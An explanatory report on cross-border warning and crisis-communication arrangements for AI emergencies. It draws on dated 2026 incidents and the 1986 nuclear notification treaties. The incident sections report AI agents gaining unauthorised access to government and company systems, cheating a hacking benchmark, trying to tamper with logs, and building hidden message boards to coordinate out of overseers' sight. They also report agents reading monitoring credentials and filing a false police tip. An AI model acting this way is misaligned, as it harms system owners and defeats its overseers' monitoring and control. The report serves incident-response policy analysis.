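# International notification and crisis communication for AI emergencies

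## What an international AI warning system has to do

International notification and crisis communication for AI emergencies are how states warn one another of dangerous events involving AI, talk during them, and act together against a system that its operators cannot stop. Other fields have had such arrangements for decades. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an opinion article, cites treaties that require states to give rapid notice when a nuclear accident could spread radiation across borders, health regulations that let the World Health Organization declare a global emergency, and cybercrime conventions that gave police forces 24-hour contact points. AI has few comparable arrangements. The United States and China, whose companies make the most capable systems, agreed only in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and have published few details of how it will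 work.

### Basic terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside what its operators intended or permitted. One example is the chatbot Grok's production of non-consensual deepfake images, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, uses the term more narrowly. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm. Events that could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses, are "AI hazards". The difference matters because warnings are most useful before harm occurs. A model that escapes its test environment and damages nothing is only a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but a neighbouring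 government would still want to know about it.

An AI emergency is an AI incident that threatens serious harm, may cross borders and needs action within hours or days. One example would be an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) disabling hospital computers in three countries. The OECD's gravest category, the "AI disaster", is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope. That category depends on damage already done, so it may exclude an emergency in which there is still time to prevent the harm.

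Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, an agent might copy itself to rented servers and keep working after its developer has closed its accounts. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a narrower definition, in which the failure of human oversight must lead to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term appears in California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety policies of some AI companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable that exist. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore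 alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) gives Anthropic's Mythos and the Chinese firm Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as examples.

A notification is a warning from one state to another, or to an international body, that a dangerous event has happened or may happen, as when a government tells its neighbours that a damaged reactor is leaking. A reporting duty requires a company to inform its own government or regulator of certain events. Senate Bill 53, for instance, covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models. The threshold is the test for whether an event calls for a report or a notification. It can be very simple, as in the World Health Organization's rules, where a single case of smallpox is enough.

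A hotline is a standing direct line between two governments for use in a crisis, like the one between Washington and Moscow that dates from 1963. An incident channel carries warnings about one kind of event, such as the new US-China channel for AI. Both need a point of contact at each end, a named office that can send and receive warnings at any hour, such as the duty desk of a national cybersecurity agency. Verification means that someone other than the sender checks whether a warning or denial is true, for example when a foreign laboratory examines the server logs behind a reported break-in.

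### Four functions

A line for warnings, a line for talks between leaders, a joint response team and an accident inquiry serve different purposes, and two states can have any one of them without the rest. Press coverage of the September agreement conflated several of them. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) referred to a "nuclear-hotline-style" channel. The White House wording in the same article is more modest: "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.

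A warning is short, early and mostly one-way. The sender may know very little, perhaps only that an agent has broken out and that some of the servers it reached are abroad. Crisis communication is an exchange about facts and intentions, and it needs officials senior enough to answer for their governments. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok quote, expects points of contact, incident classes and emergency procedures to help in the early stages, especially when the danger is miscalculation. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, similarly wants the wider US-China dialogue on AI to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

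The accidental US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows how the two functions differ. Lim and Kok recall that US officials were then unable to reach their Chinese counterparts. Beijing already knew about the bombing, so it needed a quick explanation rather than a warning.

A joint response needs engineers and legal powers more than diplomats. Someone has to cut off servers, cancel stolen passwords and repair the flaw that let the system in, possibly in several countries on the same day. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, wants governments to prepare in advance. It proposes giving AI safety and security institutes (the public bodies that study the risks of advanced models) formal crisis mandates, writing protocols for shutting models down, and drafting treaty texts that states could adopt quickly once a crisis had begun. It concedes that whether states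 use a prepared text will still depend on political will at the time. Chatham House also cites the response to WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world in 2017, as a case where direct channels between technical experts were useful.

Investigation comes afterwards and can take months. The usual model is civil aviation, whose international rules mandate no-blame inquiries into near misses, as Gomez and colleagues note. Investigation is in tension with crisis talks, and a designer would have to settle this early. Investigators want every log and message, while a government in a crisis wants to share useful information without revealing too much. Officials who expect an inquiry to quote their messages may send fewer of them.

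### The path of a warning

Suppose an AI company's agent copies itself onto servers in another country. Six steps must succeed for that country to respond. The company must recognise the event and tell its own government. That government must decide to warn the other government, which must receive the message, believe it and act on it. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about 26% of the time. The 80% figure is invented, and in practice the steps are not independent, but the calculation shows how a system can fail most of the time even when each step usually works.

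Detection depends mainly on the companies that develop AI. Somani and colleagues found that current methods rely on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with limited checking by outsiders. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, people can run and modify it without anyone monitoring them. Some events leave no recognisable trace in a developer's systems. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describe state-run influence campaigns that produced no signal at any developer and came to light only through national intelligence work and investigative journalism. An early sign of an emergency can also look like an ordinary outage.

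A company that has noticed the event may not have to report it. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and Senate Bill 53 in most cases require a report only after harm has occurred. Deadlines then allow further delay. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers can report sooner, and the code encourages this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Even so, a company could meet the five-day deadline and still report an emergency days after it ended.

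Then somebody in government has to decide to tell other countries. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a specialist in humanitarian emergencies, treats this as the practical difficulty behind all the technical ones: "who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency?" Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so a cautious official has no rule for when to stop waiting. Officials also have reasons to wait, because notifying others means admitting a failure and may show a rival which defence failed.

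Sending an alert is easier than responding to it, provided someone is there to read it. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the US-China channel or what would follow an alert.

Getting governments to believe a warning is harder than staffing the warning system. On 8 September 2026, Lim and Kok report, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and China called the charge groundless. Officials in either country who received a warning from the other that week would have had good reason to ask what the sender stood to gain. The recipient might suspect a trick to make it shut down useful computers or reveal how much it already knew. It could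 ask for proof, but the proof would often consist of a company's private logs, which the sender might be unwilling to share.

Finally, acting on a warning depends on people outside government. The host country's officials have to find the data centre, have the legal power to give its owner orders, and know what technical steps to ask for. Lim and Kok say the US proposal for an alert system lacks a key element, private-sector involvement. Without it, a warning could reach the right ministry but lead to no action.

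### Kinds of AI emergency

The path a warning takes depends on what has gone wrong. When an AI system acts on its own, its operator is best placed to notice first and send the warning, and the recipient needs technical details about where the system is, how it got in and how to stop it. Examples include the swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and the agent on foreign servers described above. The sender has to admit a failure of its own country's technology, but both governments want the same outcome.

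Misuse by people is a more awkward case for a warning system, because the person misusing the AI may work for the government receiving the warning. Gomez and colleagues applied eight criteria for international escalation to ten incidents. AI-assisted, state-sponsored espionage qualified for immediate escalation, while an alleged ricin plot did not qualify for any international response. Much misuse is a matter for one country's police. When a state is behind the misuse, a warning is useful to the other likely victims, and a bilateral channel to that state serves more for protest than for warning.

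A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and a file of them is, for practical purposes, the model itself. Someone who steals the file can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it. Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate a theft of weights before anyone has confirmed harm. They would do the same if a model helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if its developer lost control of it.

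A warning may be needed before anything has gone wrong. For example, a company may find in testing that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and reasonably expect rivals to have similar models soon. The EU's code of practice partly provides for this by asking developers to estimate when they might build a model beyond their highest risk tier, so that authorities can prepare. The sender of such a warning has to judge how much detail will help other states defend themselves and how much will teach them, or anyone who steals the warning, how to attack.

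When a military malfunction looks like an attack, the usual order is reversed and the other side sees the event first, on its own radar or in its own networks. It needs a credible assurance that nobody ordered the event, but an attacker would send the same assurance. Promises made beforehand help a little. Bessent said after the November summit in Shenzhen that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both sides keep to that, a claim of malfunction after an autonomous strike becomes more embarrassing to make and perhaps easier to believe. Civilian schemes tend to leave such cases out. The criteria of Gomez and colleagues, for example, exclude military incidents at an early stage to follow existing legal exclusions.

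### Why AI differs from a reactor or a virus

Radiation detectors in other countries can reveal a reactor accident that a state tries to hide, and sick travellers can reveal an outbreak. Many AI incidents leave no such physical trace. The evidence is in a private firm's logs, often in a form that only the firm's own engineers can interpret. Someone can copy a model to another continent over an ordinary network connection faster than officials could agree on the text of a notification, and nothing appears to be missing because the original stays in place. Foreign governments therefore depend more on the notifying state's honesty than they do in nuclear safety or public health.

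### Arrangements in late 2026

The US-China channel is the most direct attempt so far at notification between states. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. The published wording establishes an AI channel but does not require its use.

The European Union and California have reporting rules for AI developers in their jurisdictions, but the reports go to regulators, not to foreign states. The OECD offers common definitions, and its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) provides a form with 29 criteria for describing incidents the same way everywhere. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its public monitor works from news articles and takes in events one to four days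 old, so it can document incidents but is too slow to serve as an alarm.

National computer emergency teams already exchange cybersecurity warnings through international networks such as FIRST, which is global, and APCERT, its Asia-Pacific counterpart. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, counts membership of such networks and participation since 2024 in multinational exercises with AI scenarios as part of a state's capacity to share AI risk information. Governments have proposals, such as Chatham House's, for joint action against an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, but no published procedure.

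## Two AI incidents of 2026 and who was told

No agreed procedure existed for warning others about AI incidents in 2026, so the company responsible decided whom to tell. Two cases have enough dated records to trace the warnings step by step. In both, OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' computers during the company's internal work. Neither was an AI emergency, and the delays did little damage, but an urgent warning would have had to go through the same channels.

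### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and publishes spending figures through an online portal. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending got into parts of the portal closed to the public. Services Australia heard of it in September. The best evidence about the warning is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline of those documents.

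The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and then tried the Medicare portal. It got in between about 4am and 5am on 19 June. In the United States it was still 18 June, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later gave.

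| Step | Date in eastern Australia | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, about 4–5am | |
| OpenAI's security team has a written record of the entry | by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42am | at least 29 days |
| Services Australia's staff find the email | 11 September, 2.12pm | 35.5 hours |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |
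| The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | about 19 September | 4 days |
| Albanese announces it | 24 September | 5 days |

OpenAI first told the Australian government about the entry 83 days after it happened, and the announcement came on day 97. The company itself did not know about the entry for up to 54 of those days. Its security team found it while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. That review followed the discovery of the Hugging Face intrusion in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Without the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI might have found the Medicare entry much later or not at all.

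The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then the company had a record of the event. OpenAI says it meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny also cites a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Altman did not mention the incident.

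When the warning did come, OpenAI's security staff explained the weakness in the server, listed what the model had read, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Services Australia had enough information to confirm the flaw within days.

OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, even though Services Australia has a cybersecurity operations centre that works around the clock. A proper point of contact would have removed the wait of 35 and a half hours. That is only a day and a half out of 97, so better communication between the two organisations would have made little difference by itself.

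The wording of the email may have mattered more. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as one. Its chief information security officer gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. Over the following days, staff checked that the flaw was real, with help from penetration testers (specialists who attack a system to find its weak points), and began repairs. That is a sensible response to a bug report, but the email also contained the news that a foreign company's AI system had entered a government server without permission, and the officials who deal with such incidents are elsewhere.

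Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute, the National Office of Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. The delay occurred within a single government, after staff had received and checked the warning.

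Services Australia also did its checking without OpenAI's help. OpenAI had offered evidence on 10 September, but the agency did not ask the company for details until 22 September, two days before the public announcement. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would publish before Canberra was ready, since a government that learns of an incident from a company cannot control when the company makes it public.

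OpenAI and Albanese described the entry differently, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), published on the day of the announcement. OpenAI said that its model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese called the event a "hack" and said that the agent had also written files to an internal server, which OpenAI's public account did not mention and which investigators were still examining. OpenAI's own email to Services Australia largely supports Albanese's claim, though it mentions only one written file. It said that the model had read portions of internal program files and settings, and had created "a small test file" on the server and read it back. OpenAI therefore gave the agency a fuller account than it gave the public two weeks later.

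Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that Albanese said there was no evidence of access to personal information. OpenAI's review likewise found no sign that the model had seen patient records or credentials, deleted anything or set up continuing access.

Australia responded with a taskforce and a "rapid review" by government agencies. According to Information Age, the incident strengthened the Labor government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

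### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the production systems that run Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol with a test called ExploitGym, and the agents went looking for the test's answers. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

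OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board that let agents communicate when they were supposed to work separately, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out an internal software server, responders found that someone or something had administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, tightened access over two days and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July, but by the next day agents were on the public internet again.

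OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, says more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The failure was partly one of internal notification. A team had seen the message board in May, and the responders of 27 June also knew of it, but the leaders of the 5 July incident response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, adds that the work on 5 July cleared the board by chance. Agents had built a new one by 8 July.

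One warning from those weeks did go out quickly. On 6 July, a day after finding the compromised server, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw. Security teams have long had customs for reporting a flaw to a software supplier, covering whom to write to, what to include and how long to keep quiet. There was no comparable custom for telling an outside organisation that an AI agent had been in its systems.

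Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's security team, working with its own AI agents, stopped the activity on the company's servers, and the company publicly disclosed the incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

An alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure led the company to discover that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert on 19 July, but staff saw no connection to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own clean-up, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI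 accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

Chance played a large part in this. OpenAI says the attacks on its own systems were not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, so if agents had not attacked those systems on 19 July, the alert that started its response would not have come. By then, OpenAI had gone four days without connecting Hugging Face's public notice to its own tests. Each company had logs the other lacked and little to gain by hiding them, and once they compared records, they established the link within a day.

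Hugging Face also wanted to know what the intruder had been trying to do. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. Hugging Face could compare that impression with what OpenAI knew about the agents' task. A government looking at a similar intrusion from abroad would also need to know the intruder's aim, but would have fewer ways to find out.

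According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models when OpenAI's staff contacted it. A team that can run its models on its own machines does not depend on a supplier's permission. Commercial models have safeguards against dangerous hacking requests, and they may refuse to analyse an attack in the middle of an incident because the request can look much like a request to carry one out. OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity and offered to help its team use OpenAI's models for defence.

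### Governments and the shutdown

OpenAI mentions no government in its description of its initial response to the Hugging Face intrusion. It names Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, and says it contacted the owners of other affected services directly. Officials may have had private calls that have not been made public. The government involvement on record began in late August, about five weeks after the public disclosure, when Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, as Sabin reports.

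OpenAI's public post on 21 July partly served as a notification, since any government could read it, but it came eight days after the intrusion had ended. If the agents had still been active on servers in several countries, officials there would not have known whom to ask for help during those eight days.

After Hugging Face contained the activity on its side, OpenAI had to stop the agents at their source. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off network access. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 25 July, the company halted all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. On 29 July, it found another version from the same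 family still running and shut it down.

That took nine days, even though conditions were about as favourable as they are likely to be for a shutdown. The models ran in OpenAI's own research environment, the company needed no foreign official's consent, and its executives wanted the work stopped. Sabin also reports that agents had read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors, which might have let them interfere with later alarms. Whether the episode counts as loss of control is debatable. OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, but for about twelve days it did not. Containment across borders would also involve machines that the developer does not own.

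### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a report on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside team's was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research.

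OpenAI attributed the incident to the way its models pursue a score. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible to complete as set, the models kept trying for long periods, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goals. Sabin notes that in some training runs, models had received rewards after using unintended methods, which can reinforce the habit. OpenAI also reported that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, and that a review system it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' actions. These results come from OpenAI's own tests of its own safeguards. Even if they are accurate, they show a gap in detection, because OpenAI had deliberately switched those safeguards off during the evaluation to measure what the models could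 do, so its most capable models ran with the least supervision before anyone outside the company knew they existed.

The outside team concentrated on the agents' behaviour. According to Muncaster, it counted 1,206 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and over 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, says the agents worked out a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs. An investigator, or a foreign government that received logs as proof of a warning, would have to ask whether the agents had altered them.

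The team had limited access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. The report covers 26 June to 13 July, while Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the incident as the week from 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the messages staff noticed in May and everything the company did after Hugging Face's disclosure. So the independent work tests OpenAI's account of what the agents did much better than its account of who knew about it and when they passed it on, which is the part a government receiving warnings would most need to trust.

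The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents of this kind and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation. METR had documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies. Its proposal is meant to find causes rather than raise alarms, but keeping such a log would also make it easier for a company to notice incidents.

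### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic, like OpenAI, discovered incidents by searching old records. After the Hugging Face disclosure, it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and on 30 July it described three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, which the company's own monitoring had also missed for seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August only because they were assembling transcripts requested by METR, an outside evaluator. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass marked 9.2 million for review by Claude, and found nothing else as serious. It says that it notified all the affected parties.

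On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers milder behaviour. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It withheld the names of the affected organisations, it says, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses. It judges that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

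One agency, the Philadelphia police, identified itself. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was following instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website, offering information it did not have. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

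The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was 81 days from the submission, almost the same as the 83 that Australia waited. Anthropic did tell the police before it published, and they found the submission in their records and confirmed what had happened to it, according to their statement in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter had already prevented the harm, without anyone knowing that an AI system had written the tip.

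Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Its agents had also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). The White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump had created on 4 October, responded by demanding that AI companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, and called the requirement "not optional". A company can disclose only what it knows its agents have done, so in the Medicare case the requirement would have removed the 29 days in which OpenAI had a record and said nothing, but not the 54 days before that.

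## Nuclear accidents: the 1986 notification and assistance conventions

Since 1986, states have had a treaty duty to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident that may spread radiation abroad. Governments accepted the duty after the Soviet Union kept silent for almost three days about the explosion at Chernobyl. A companion treaty covers the help states give one another afterwards. Several proposals for AI start from these two treaties. In the 40 years since, the system has worked badly in some accidents.

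### How the world learned of Chernobyl

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23am Moscow time on Saturday 26 April 1986. The wind carried radioactive material towards Scandinavia. According to Kyiv Post, staff arriving for work at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm one after another just before 7am local time on Monday. Managers could not find the source, and after about an hour they raised the alert level and sent some 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away.

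Forsmark's managers were evacuating their power station, although the leak was at Chernobyl. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), Sweden had organised its radiation emergency services mainly around its own 12 reactors, so they were prepared for a leak at home. Lars Wahlström, a radiology supervisor at Forsmark, told WISE International that colleagues were already talking of leaving when news came that Finland had detected radioactivity too. Readings from elsewhere in Sweden and an analysis of the winds then indicated a source to the east.

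Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, Time reported. At 9pm in Moscow a television newscaster acknowledged in four sentences that there had been an accident at Chernobyl and a reactor was damaged, and mentioned aid to those affected, a government commission and unspecified countermeasures. Nearly 68 hours had passed since the explosion, and 12 since the alarm at Forsmark. The White House had apparently heard nothing through diplomatic channels, its spokesman told UPI (1986). The Soviet government gave a full account only on 25 August, at a meeting in Vienna.

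### What the notification convention requires

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, hosted the meeting. It promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites to check that material is not being diverted to weapons. Government experts had already drafted two treaties there in about four weeks of July and August. The IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

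The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) contains the duty to warn. Article 1 applies it to an accident that releases radioactive material, or probably will, if the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A state therefore has to give warning before anyone abroad is harmed, and even before anything has leaked. The convention sets no numerical threshold, so the state that had the accident judges what is likely and what would be significant.

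The article covers, among other things, any reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores and the transport of nuclear fuel. It applies to both the state's own facilities and private companies under its jurisdiction, so a government must warn its neighbours even when a company caused the accident.

Article 2 requires the state to tell the IAEA "forthwith", along with every country that is or may be physically affected, what has happened, when and where, and to follow up "promptly" with details. It may contact those countries directly or through the agency. Under article 4, the IAEA passes the first message on to all parties, its own member states and relevant international organisations.

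Article 5 lists the details a notification must include, as far as the sender has them. The Soviet announcement of 28 April covered very few of them. The list adapts fairly well to an AI agent that has escaped onto servers abroad, although the counterparts below are only illustrations.

| What article 5 requires | In the Soviet announcement | Possible counterpart for an escaped AI agent |
|---|---|---|
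| Time, place and nature of the accident | Place, and a damaged reactor | When it got out, and to which servers |
| Facility or activity involved | Chernobyl power station | Which model, doing what task |
| Cause and likely development | Nothing | The flaw it used, and what it may try next |
| Character and quantity of the release | Nothing | Number of copies, and the passwords they hold |
| Weather and water conditions | Nothing | Networks through which it could spread |
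| Results of monitoring | Nothing | Server logs and traces to search for |
| Protective measures outside the site | "Measures", unspecified | Accounts closed, passwords cancelled |
| Expected behaviour of the release over time | Nothing | How long the copies can pay for or steal computing power |

The sender must update this information at intervals until the emergency ends, and may mark parts of it confidential. Affected states can ask for more, and the sender must answer promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". Under article 7 every party names a point of contact that is available continuously, and the IAEA keeps the list. Services Australia's tip-off inbox would not have met that standard, because staff opened it once a day.

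Article 1's list does not include nuclear weapons. Article 3 covers them indirectly, under a clause by which states "may notify" other nuclear accidents. The five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would use this clause for accidents involving their weapons, but nothing obliges them to.

The notification convention sets no penalty for a state that fails to report an accident. A state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but article 11 lets any party opt out of both when it joins. This made the treaty easy to sign. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, which it did on 27 October 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, including the United States, China and Russia.

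### What the assistance convention offers

The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) allows help only on request. Any party that needs help may ask for it, whether or not the accident began on its territory. The countries it asks must promptly decide whether they can help and on what terms, and they may refuse. Parties also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend.

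The requesting state directs the work on its own territory, while the helper's team leader directly supervises the helper's staff and equipment. The requesting state reimburses the costs unless the help is offered free. The helper can also waive or postpone payment, with particular regard to the needs of developing countries.

The liability rules strongly favour the helpers. The requesting state may not sue them for damage they do while helping. It must handle claims that others bring against them, and compensate them for deaths, injuries and lost equipment, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Visiting staff are also immune from arrest and prosecution for acts they perform as part of their duties. A state may reject many of these terms when it joins.

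These clauses are less well known, but they may be more useful for AI. An engineer from a foreign AI company who enters a hospital's network to remove an agent could break computer-crime laws or crash a machine that patients depend on. Few companies would let their staff do this without an agreement on who pays if that happens. The convention also requires both sides to keep what they learn confidential and use it only for the assistance, which would matter to both the hospital and the AI developer.

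### How the IAEA runs the system

Most of the day-to-day arrangements came after the treaties. The IAEA set up its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna in 2005, and the centre is on call around the clock. National contact points file and read reports on a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. When a message arrives, the centre checks it with the sender, forwards it and offers help.

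The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to explain the severity of events to the public. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Countries rate their own events. The rating does not determine whether the duty to notify applies, but the IAEA encourages countries to share information about events rated level 2 or above within 24 hours.

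Exercises keep the contact points working. The simplest ones test whether anybody answers a message, and how fast. Such a drill might have revealed the problem with Services Australia's inbox. The largest exercises, held every few years, simulate a severe accident and involve dozens of countries. The one in June 2025 simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant.

### Three tests

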